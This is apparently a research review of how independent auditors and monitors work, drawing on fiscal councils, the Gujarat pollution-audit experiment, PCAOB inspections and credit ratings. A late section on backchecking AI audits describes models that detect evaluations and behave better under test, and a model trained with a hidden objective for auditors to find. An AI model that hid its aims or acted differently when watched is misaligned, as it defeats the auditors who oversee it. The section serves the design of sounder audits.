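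Linos and Pegram found complaint-handling particularly useful, while Carver and Handley found that complaints bodies did not detectably reduce torture. The findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. An ombudsman can resolve thousands of disputes about pensions and land, and gain enough public support to survive, without deterring police officers from beating suspects. People in custody may also be too afraid to complain while those officers still control what happens to them.

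Carver and Handley did not find that complaints bodies deter abuse, but they say in another post on International Law Observer that this doesn't mean the bodies fail, since they can still help individual victims. A legislature that wants an office to be popular and well informed has good reason to let it take complaints, but to prevent hidden abuse the office also needs the power to inspect.

### Fiscal councils

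Fiscal councils are easier to judge, because budget results eventually show whether forecasts were right. Governments have an incentive to forecast too much growth, since an optimistic forecast lets them promise tax cuts or spending without admitting to a larger deficit. Councils publicly check these forecasts, and some produce the official forecast themselves. Many also report on whether the government follows its fiscal rules, such as a limit on the deficit.

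About 50 countries had fiscal councils by the end of 2021. An International Monetary Fund dataset records whether each council has a legal guarantee of independence, special protection for its budget and a right to government information. It also covers staffing, duties and influence on the public debate. A legal guarantee is easy to find in a statute, but deciding whether a council has a "high media impact" takes some judgement.

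Researchers judge forecasts by their bias and their accuracy. If a government's deficit forecasts are too low by 2 percent of national income one year and too high by 2 percent the next, the average error is zero, so the forecasts show no bias. They are still inaccurate, because the average size of the error is 2 percent. Forecasts that are too low by 1 percent every year are biased but more accurate.

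Debrun and Kinda, who introduced the dataset in 2014, found that effective councils tended to have day-to-day independence from politics, a role in producing or publicly assessing forecasts, a strong presence in public debate, and an explicit duty to monitor fiscal rules. In 2018, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues used a later version of the data and found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules.

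Better forecasts are more convincing evidence than better compliance, because a government can comply with a deficit limit by moving spending off its books or loosening the limit, neither of which improves its finances. Media presence is also hard to interpret, because coverage may give a council influence, or journalists may pay more attention to a council that already has it.

Britain's experience in September 2022 suggests that legal independence does little if the government can bypass the monitor when making a major decision. The Office for Budget Responsibility was established by statute and had a guaranteed right to information and a high public profile. But the government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office, which had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government bonds, and the government soon reversed most of the cuts. In 2024 Parliament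 required the Treasury to request an assessment from the office before any very large budget measure, and required the office to produce one if the Treasury didn't ask.

### Governments that are willing to be watched

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that good conduct may lead to the safeguard, rather than result from it (reverse causation). A government that already intends to behave well has less to fear from a strong monitor and may be more willing to create one. Its good behaviour then makes the monitor look effective. The comparisons can also mislead when something else, such as a new democratic government, produces both the safeguard and the good conduct.

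The effect can be large. In a hypothetical group of 20 countries with equally sized economies, 10 careful governments miss their deficit forecasts by 1 percent of national income and 10 careless ones miss by 3 percent. Eight careful governments and two careless ones set up fiscal councils, which don't change the size of the errors. The average error is 1.4 percent in countries with a council and 2.6 percent in the others. A researcher who only compared the two groups would conclude that councils nearly halve the error.

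The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Ireland and Portugal created fiscal councils during the debt crisis, when their public finances were very weak, which makes councils appear linked to bad budgets. If the finances then recover for other reasons, comparing the same country before and after will make the council look more effective than it was.

Closures cause a similar problem. Hungary's government cut off funding for its first Fiscal Council within weeks of the council criticising it, so that council produced very little data. If governments tend to close the councils that trouble them, the surviving councils will disproportionately be in countries where the government didn't mind the criticism.

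Linos and Pegram address part of the problem by controlling for democracy and other national differences, and by analysing less democratic states separately. Neither step accounts for a government's private willingness to be watched. However, their earlier paper, *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), found that democracies and authoritarian states both closely followed the parts of the Paris Principles that used firm language. Some governments therefore adopted safeguards because of an international text, not because they were unusually keen on oversight.

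Where the wording was flexible, authoritarian states ignored the task or even did less of it. Since complaint-handling is optional under the Principles, the governments that allow it may be more willing than average to hear criticism. Reverse causation is therefore a serious concern for complaint-handling, which did particularly well in the 2017 study. *The design of national human rights institutions*, a thesis at the London School of Economics, examines the related question of why some countries give their institutions stronger powers than others.

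Carver and Handley followed each country for three decades, which removes permanent differences such as geography or legal tradition from comparisons over time, but not the effect of political change. Chile's dictatorship ended in 1990, and South Africa held its first democratic election in 1994. New governments of this kind may stop torturing their opponents, admit visitors to prisons and rewrite police rules within a few years, which makes it hard for any statistical method to separate the effects of these steps. The strong result for detention practice is also weakened by the possibility that police let suspects call a lawyer because they have already stopped beating them.

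EU rules from 2013 required every euro country to have an independent body to monitor its fiscal rules, so some governments had to create or strengthen a council whether they wanted to or not. This makes the European evidence more credible, though the same rules also tightened supervision of national budgets, which could have improved forecasts without any council. A 2024 directive extended the requirement to all EU members and added provisions for adequate funding, access to information and freedom to communicate publicly. Members had until the end of 2025 to comply. Once several years of budgets are available, researchers could compare the countries that had to change their laws with those that already met the standard.

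### Where the evidence agrees, and what it can't separate

The evidence from all these fields supports doing more than legally requiring a monitor. Debrun and Kinda linked good results to particular features of a council, Linos and Pegram to formal safeguards, and Carver and Handley to what officials did in practice as well as what the law required. Carver and Handley's finding is a reason not to judge a monitor by its statute alone.

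Monitors also seem to be more effective when they have an audience outside the government. Handling complaints gives human rights institutions public support, and the more effective fiscal councils are prominent in public debate. Prison monitors are a partial exception, since some of their influence comes through recommendations that officials adopt quietly.

| Evidence | Most persuasive finding | Largest remaining doubt |
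|---|---|---|
| Human rights institutions | Safeguards go with effectiveness even in authoritarian states | Accreditation grades partly reward the safeguards themselves |
| Torture prevention | Independent visits go with less torture | Democratic change may have brought both |
| Fiscal councils | Countries with councils have less optimistic forecasts | Careful governments may be more likely to create councils |

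Comparisons across countries cannot show which individual safeguard leads to better results. If each of the seven design features is rated either strong or weak, there are 128 possible combinations, which is more than the number of countries with a human rights institution and over twice the number with a fiscal council. Most combinations also never occur, because governments that write good laws tend to copy the same international standard, and so include fixed terms, protection from dismissal and a secure budget together.

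The effects of appointment, removal protection and funding are therefore especially hard to tell apart. Access is somewhat easier to study, since some prison monitors are allowed to arrive unannounced and others aren't, but countries that allow surprise visits probably differ in other ways too. The effects of consequences are even harder to study with these data, because nearly all these bodies can only advise. The data also can't show how the auditee-pays model affects results, since public money funds almost all these bodies and the officials they monitor can't hire a competitor.

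## Field experiments on auditors and audits

An experiment can show what happens when an auditee stops choosing and paying its auditor, which comparisons between countries can't. Researchers change the arrangement for a random half of a group of factories and leave the other half as it was. The two halves should otherwise be alike on average, so the change is the most likely cause of any large difference that follows. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran such an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). At the time, they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of private auditors.

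### Audits that cost less than the tests

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required the state's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

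The rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the board punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about 10 percent of the plants at least once.

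Audit prices suggest that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use, and its review of them was mostly a formality. Industry went to court to have the requirement thrown out, arguing that the board did not follow up on the audits.

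### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The 240 control plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

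They also introduced backchecks, in which technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same outlets. The staff came without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the firms they checked. An auditor who made up readings had about a 20 percent chance of a backcheck at any one plant and, if the selections were independent, about an 89 percent chance of at least one backcheck across ten plants.

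In the second year the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy. They scored each auditor by the gap between its readings and the backchecks, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. If an auditor reported 28 milligrams per litre for a common measure of organic waste in water, just under the limit of 30, and the backcheck found 231, the gap would score −1, because the standard deviation for that pollutant was about 203. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

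Averaging over many readings was essential. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so even honest auditors and backcheckers will sometimes get different readings. One mismatch therefore proves little, but daily changes can't explain why an auditor's figures are lower than the backchecks at plant after plant.

### Readings just below the limit

At the control plants, auditors reported only 7 percent of readings for particulates (fine solid matter in chimney gases) as over the legal limit, but 59 percent of backcheck readings were over it. A suspiciously high share of the auditors' readings, 73 percent, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings.

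Cleaner operation on audit days could explain some of this gap without any misreporting by the auditors, but probably not all of it. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, whereas backcheckers arrived unannounced. But plants in the treatment group also knew when the auditor was coming, and the gap there was much smaller. Cleaner audit days also wouldn't explain why auditors reported fewer very low readings than the backcheckers did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

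Across all pollutants, 56 percent of backchecks at control plants were within the limits, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The treatment reduced this overstatement by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors in the treatment group were still dishonest. In that group, 39 percent of auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the backchecks.

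Nine audit firms worked in both groups at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the treatment did not merely attract more honest firms. The difference also suggests that a lack of skill did not cause the low-quality audits, since a firm that didn't know how to measure pollution would have done badly in both groups.

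### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. For the measure of organic waste described above, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is larger than the legal limit itself.

This result is less certain than the one on honest reporting. Most of the fall came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on several control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

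The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The board's penalties may explain why average pollution fell while compliance barely changed. The board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an accurate report, and they accounted for nearly all the improvement. A plant at 1.3 times the limit had little reason to spend money on getting under it.

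The experiment doesn't show directly how honest reports changed the plants' behaviour. The researchers presume that managers expected the board to act on more reliable information. If so, the result depended on the threat of penalties, which was not part of the treatment. The researchers tentatively estimate the total cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300.

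### What the experiment can't separate

Every treated plant got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to assignment, the central pool, the backchecks or the bonus. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group for a reliable answer.

The evidence about individual parts of the treatment is weaker. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the bonus began, at the start of the second year. That timing suggests the bonus helped. But the second year also began with a new allocation of auditors, and by then each auditor had seen its first-year accuracy score, so either could have contributed to the jump.

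Backchecks may also have improved reporting on their own. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers backchecked some control plants without having told auditors that this could happen. Firms that had recently had a control plant backchecked then reported more accurately at other control plants, probably because they realised that someone might be checking.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another, which is consistent with the incentive model of auditing but is not an experimental finding. A legislature that copies only the central pool, or only the random assignment, would be adopting a scheme that the Gujarat experiment did not test.

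### After the experiment

The board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, an impact-evaluation funder that supported the study. The revised scheme followed in January 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants across the state, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials choose who audits which plant, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Plants pay a fixed cost. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian state* describes the adopted changes as "part of those tested", which leaves it unclear how much of the original package the board kept. The board was still allotting auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment Of Environment* (2020).

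India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined the scheme a few years later and concluded that its "very purpose" was "defeated". *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, reviews reports on 26 industrial units, including power stations, refineries and cement works, for the two years from 2017 to 2019. It found that only six of the 26 reports assessed the total quantity of air pollution, and five of those six calculated it incorrectly. It also found that some readings did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous sensors, and that the public could not see the reports.

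That verdict doesn't refute the experiment, because CAG mainly complained about missing calculations and secrecy, and it looked at many large units, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. Readings taken on different days can also differ without anyone misreporting them. But better incentives for auditors are of limited use if the regulator has no time to read their reports. The board was short of staff and had not questioned the auditors about the missing data. Between 2007 and 2020, the number of permits it had granted under three main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter. The state abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018.

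A national version is now beginning. Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require that registered auditors be assigned to projects at random, and forbid them to accept gifts from auditees or audit their own earlier work. The Rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, so the ministry can still decide whether plants will pay auditors directly. An auditor's tasks under the Rules also include audits that the project's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. A March 2026 government press release, reprinted by TaxTMI, announced that the National Productivity Council, a state body, would certify the auditors and monitor their work.

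### Does more auditing help?

The Gujarat experiment changed the auditors' incentives. Other experiments have varied only how often audits happen, with mixed results.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The study covered 608 villages in East and Central Java (J-PAL, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*). Normally the government audited about 4 percent of such projects. Before building began, Olken had officials tell a random group of villages that government auditors would definitely examine their projects.

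To measure theft without relying on the villages' accounts, he had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock and sand they contained, and his team surveyed local prices and wages. The missing money was the difference between what the village said it had spent and this independent estimate of the cost. This was a kind of backcheck on the villages instead of the auditors. Making audits certain reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points.

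Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where project officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the spending. Villagers notice when their own wages don't arrive, but auditors were better at reducing theft with no obvious victim, such as putting too little gravel in a road. The audits also had a side effect. Officials in the audited villages gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which the auditors were less likely to count as a violation.

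From 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency held public lotteries to choose small and medium-sized municipalities, audited their use of federal money, and published the results. Ferraz and Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) compared mayors whose audits were published before the 2004 election with those whose audits came out afterwards. Voters were less likely to re-elect a mayor if they learned about corruption before the election, especially where a local radio station could spread the news.

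The lottery could pick the same municipality twice, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Corruption was about 8 percent lower in the previously audited ones. They attribute most of this to fear of prosecution and other legal penalties, and less to fear of losing votes. The audits' effect therefore probably depended on prosecutors and courts acting on the findings.

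*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) examined another Brazilian experiment, which temporarily raised a municipality's yearly chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The increase reduced corruption in purchasing, but the researchers found no improvement in the quality of basic health care. Auditors can check purchasing invoices and bids against the rules, but a rushed or careless consultation leaves little evidence for them to find.

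The Gujarat team also ran an experiment on inspection frequency alongside its experiment on auditors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which the board's own inspectors visited a random group of plants, and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. An earlier version of the paper reported that the treated plants were more than twice as likely to get an inspection and a citation for a violation, so judging the programme by its inspection and citation records would have overstated its effect on compliance.

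Duflo and colleagues favour the explanation that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. Inspectors already had a rough idea of which plants polluted most. Under the usual system, half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. If one plant in ten is an extreme polluter, nine out of ten random visits will go to other plants, on which the board rarely imposes its harshest penalties. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from a model of how plants and inspectors behave, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

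Random selection worked in Brazil and achieved little in Gujarat, partly because the existing systems differed. Without the lottery, a Brazilian mayor faced little risk of a thorough federal audit, and the government could have sent auditors only to its opponents. In Gujarat, the random visits were added to inspections that already targeted the dirtiest plants. A regulator with good information and no reason to favour anyone should mostly choose its own targets. It still needs some random checks to find offenders it doesn't suspect and to show that it isn't protecting its friends.

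Extra audits seem to change conduct when the auditee expects them, when they are likely to find the violations that matter, and when someone will act on the findings. They can also push auditees towards whatever auditors examine least. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz describe an example from Chile in *Distortion by Audit*. Auctions for public contracts involved more procedural steps than direct awards, so auditors found more errors in them. After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions and made more direct awards, although auctions are usually more competitive.

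### Backchecking an AI audit

The experiments in Gujarat and Indonesia depended on physical measurement. In Gujarat, the legal limit for particulates is a number, and a second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later. Without these repeat measurements, the researchers could not have shown that auditors were lying, paid them for accuracy or known whether the reform had worked.

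AI audits contain some claims of this kind, such as a model's score on a test, but many of their claims are conclusions like "the developer's safeguards are adequate" or "the remaining risk is acceptable". No instrument measures whether a risk is acceptable. The table lists some typical claims, starting with those that are easiest to backcheck.

| Claim in the audit report | How a second team could check it | What the check could miss |
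|---|---|---|
| The company released the same model that the auditor tested. | Compare digital fingerprints of the model files. | Changes to the filters and instructions around the model |
| The model answers 70 percent of questions on a test of dangerous knowledge. | Put new questions of the same kind to a saved copy of the model. | Abilities that appear only with better prompts or tools |
| The model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with weapons. | Send fresh requests through ordinary customer accounts. | Rare tricks that get round the refusals |
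| Training used fewer than 10^26 operations. | Recalculate from the size of the model and its data, and compare with chip and electricity records. | False records, if the company supplies all of them |
| Staff followed the company's safety procedures. | Pick past decisions at random, read the original records and interview the people involved. | Reviews that took place but were superficial |
| Outsiders could not steal the model. | Hire another team to try. | Weaknesses that neither team found |
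| The remaining risk is acceptable. | Ask a second panel to judge the same evidence without seeing the first verdict. | Mistakes that both panels share |

For test scores, a backcheck can follow the Gujarat method closely. Suppose an auditor reports that a model answered 70 percent of 400 questions correctly, and a second team tests it on another 400 from the same large pool. If the two scores differ only by chance, they will usually be within about 6 percentage points of each other, so a second score of 85 percent would need an explanation. If the report concerned a dangerous ability, the auditor may have understated it, or the second team may have been better at getting the model to perform. To tell these apart, the auditor must keep its exact prompts, settings and raw results. The developer must also keep a copy of the model as it was on the day of the test, because an update could otherwise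 explain the difference.

Laws in Illinois, California and New York apply only above 10^26 training operations. A common approximation of that number is 6 times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. In Gujarat, a cluster of reports just below a legal limit was a sign of false reporting. Only a few companies train models of this size, so a regulator couldn't rely on such a pattern and would have to check individual reports that come close to the threshold.

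A plant's managers can clean up for a visit, but the smoke itself doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it. An AI model's behavior may depend on whether the model detects a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance. If a model behaves better during tests, an auditor and a backchecker who both use obvious tests will get the same wrong answer. Their agreement would show that the auditor reported the test honestly, but not that the model is safe in ordinary use. Requests that look like those of real customers reduce this problem, as unannounced visits do for factories, but may not remove it.

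When a second team backchecks an auditor's security claim, a successful break-in shows that the claim was wrong. A failed break-in doesn't fully confirm the claim, because the team may have been unlucky or less skilled than a real attacker.

### When there is nothing to remeasure

Regulators can still test auditors where no second measurement exists. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat because pollution varied enough on its own. For AI, a regulator could hide a fault in a model and give the model to auditors without telling them what the fault is.

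In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could send the model messages but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. Exercises like this measure auditors' ability to find a problem and show how much access they need. They are a weaker test of honesty, because the auditors know they are being assessed. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

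Judgments about risk are the hardest to check. Food inspectors often disagreed about the same kitchen, so a second panel is useful for revealing when a verdict depends on who gives it. But two panels that agree can both be wrong, because experts with the same training may make the same mistake. A regulator could also ask auditors to turn part of their verdict into predictions, for example that no outside researcher will find a reliable way around the model's safeguards within six months. The regulator could then see which auditors tend to be too optimistic. This works poorly for rare disasters, because an auditor who wrongly calls a 1 percent yearly risk negligible will usually look right for decades.

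AI also has a much smaller audit market, with only a handful of leading developers and few outside teams able to evaluate their models. The first year in Gujarat involved 42 audit firms and hundreds of similar plants, so random assignment was easy and each firm produced enough readings to estimate its accuracy. In AI, repeated checks of many claims within one audit could provide some of the missing data. Assignments might also need to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields where an auditor needs a long time to learn about each client. Every backcheck would give another team access to sensitive models, so that team's security would need to be as good as the first team's.

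Backchecking only the easy claims can skew a developer's effort. If the developer knows that a second team will rerun its test scores but nobody will revisit its judgment about risk, it has reason to focus on the scores. Chile's public bodies reacted similarly to audits. A regulator can reduce this incentive by choosing which claims to backcheck after the auditor has signed the report, and by having a second panel review some judgments, even though agreement on a judgment proves less than a reproduced score.

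## Financial, rating and factory audits: what records show about who pays and who inspects

Researchers can rarely run an experiment like Gujarat's on the auditors of large companies, so they study events that happened to create a similar comparison. For example, some governments refused to let American inspectors see local auditors' files, and a credit rating agency changed whom it charged. Records of such events often cover far more cases than the Gujarat trial did, but the groups being compared may differ in ways that nobody measured.

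### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron hid debts and inflated its profits for years before it went bankrupt in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. As Enron came under investigation, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then the firm had almost no staff left. Andersen's clients left within months, as the reputation theory predicts, but the risk of losing them hadn't made the firm report what was wrong at Enron.

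WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, went bankrupt in July 2002 after admitting to billions of dollars in false accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the same month, with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate. Until then, audit firms had mostly supervised one another through peer reviews.

| Problem | What the Act changed |
|---|---|
| Auditors earned large fees from their audit clients for other work | Auditors may not sell audit clients certain services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. They may still sell tax advice if the audit committee approves. |
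| Auditors grew close to the managers they audited | The partner in charge must hand over after five years, although the firm can stay. |
| Managers chose the auditor | An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor. |
| No public body inspected audit firms | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards, inspects audits, and can fine or ban auditors. A compulsory fee pays for it. |

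Congress moved the choice of auditor from managers to directors, who represent shareholders. But the company still pays the audit firm, which depends on it for next year's fee.

The PCAOB's inspections are a form of backcheck. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff who did the work. Every year they visit each firm with 100 or more listed clients, and they visit other firms at least once every three years. The law requires a public report on each inspection, but criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

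### What inspections do to audits

The PCAOB must inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, including auditors based abroad, but some governments kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive, and reported more material weaknesses, which are serious gaps in a client's internal controls. Their clients also manipulated reported profits less.

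The comparison is fairly convincing because governments decided which auditors could be inspected, so the better auditors did not just volunteer. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, and the benefit appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator. The countries that let inspectors in could still have been improving their audits in other ways at the same time.

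Going-concern opinions are the least reliable of the three measures. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* found, using PCAOB inspection data, that audits with such an opinion were more likely to have deficiencies. An auditor may issue one partly to protect itself from blame, so more going-concern opinions don't always mean better work.

China, the most important country to refuse access, let the inspectors in during 2022 after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The inspectors examined eight audits by two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven. Eight audits are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that those firms had not kept up good standards without inspection.

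*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examines how audit firms respond to criticism from inspectors. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, its auditors began to issue more adverse opinions on clients' controls. Those opinions were warranted, so the auditors weren't just becoming more cautious. Audit fees also rose.

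Inspections also seem to improve audits that the PCAOB does not inspect. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Their audits improved more after the auditor's first inspection than they had under the threat of inspection alone. This makes it less likely that auditors only tidied up the files they expected inspectors to read.

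*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) measured investors' response to inspections of auditors, using the fact that inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end. Once a company's auditor came under the new system, share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in its reported profits, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more.

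Critics point to how many deficiencies inspectors still find. In *Twenty Years, Forty %?*, a statement she made as a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, Peirce (2023) questioned what investors were getting for the PCAOB's $385 million budget. After two decades, the PCAOB expected to find deficiencies in about 40 percent of the audits it reviewed. The challenge is fair, but the journal version of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* notes that inspectors don't choose audits at random, so the rate doesn't describe audits in general.

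Inspectors also need to keep secret what they plan to inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case.

### Other services and rotation

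The evidence for restricting auditors' other services was already mixed when Congress restricted them. American companies began to disclose what they paid their auditors for other work in 2001, and Frankel, Johnson and Nelson analysed 3,074 of these disclosures the next year. Companies that bought relatively more other services were more likely to only just meet analysts' profit forecasts. They also made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can use to shift profit from one year to another. In 2003 Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew repeated the analysis on a similar sample, and most of the pattern disappeared when they adjusted for how well each company was doing.

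DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied 1,158 companies in financial distress and found that auditors who earned more from a client for non-audit services were no less likely to warn that it might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz found no reliable link between later corrections to a company's accounts and the fees it paid its auditor for designing financial computer systems or for internal auditing, both of which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business.

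These results weaken the case for a broad ban but don't settle the question. Companies choose how much to buy from their auditor, and honest ones may buy more because they are more willing to let the auditor see their business. Disasters on Enron's scale are also too rare to show up in such samples. In the experiment with 73 audit partners, the prospect of future income biased how they read the evidence.

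When only the audit partner rotates, the new partner inherits the firm's files but works for a firm that still wants to keep the client. Rotating the whole firm removes that motive, since the firm will lose the client soon anyway, but the new auditors start with little knowledge of the company.

In 2021 Gipper, Hail and Leuz examined audit partner rotation in the United States with PCAOB data. Audit quality did not fall as partners neared the end of their five-year terms, and there was little sign that new partners improved it. Lennox, Wu and Zhang had found more benefit in China, where auditors corrected clients' draft accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first.

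Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms regularly since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that a new firm spent about 17 percent more hours than normal on its first audit and charged 16 percent less, then made up the discount through higher fees later. The quality of clients' reported profits was lower in the new auditor's first three years than afterwards. Similarly, in the United States, Carcello and Nagy found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client, and no more likely after a long relationship. However, companies in trouble may change auditors more often, so the change itself may not be the cause.

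The US and the EU have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence. The PCAOB asked for comments on compulsory firm rotation in 2011, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid it, and the PCAOB dropped the idea. The EU made rotation compulsory in 2014, normally after ten years, although member states may allow up to 20 if the company invites competing bids.

### Who pays for a bond rating

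A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

A 2012 study by Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where it had more reason to please the issuer. Moody's serves as a control, because a change in the economy should have affected both agencies'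 ratings.

S&P may have been too strict before 1974, so a higher rating isn't necessarily a worse one. Bonsall studied the same two switches in 2014 and came to a more favourable conclusion. Issuer-paid ratings reflected more about companies' future profits, possibly because issuers share more information with an agency they have hired.

The issuer-pays model did the most harm before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another that would give it. Many securities backed by risky mortgages had top ratings when the housing market collapsed.

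In 2011, Becker and Milbourn tested whether competition between agencies improves ratings by studying the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency, between 1995 and 2006. In industries where Fitch gained more of the market, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. This fits the reputation theory, because competition reduces the future profits an agency would lose by being dishonest.

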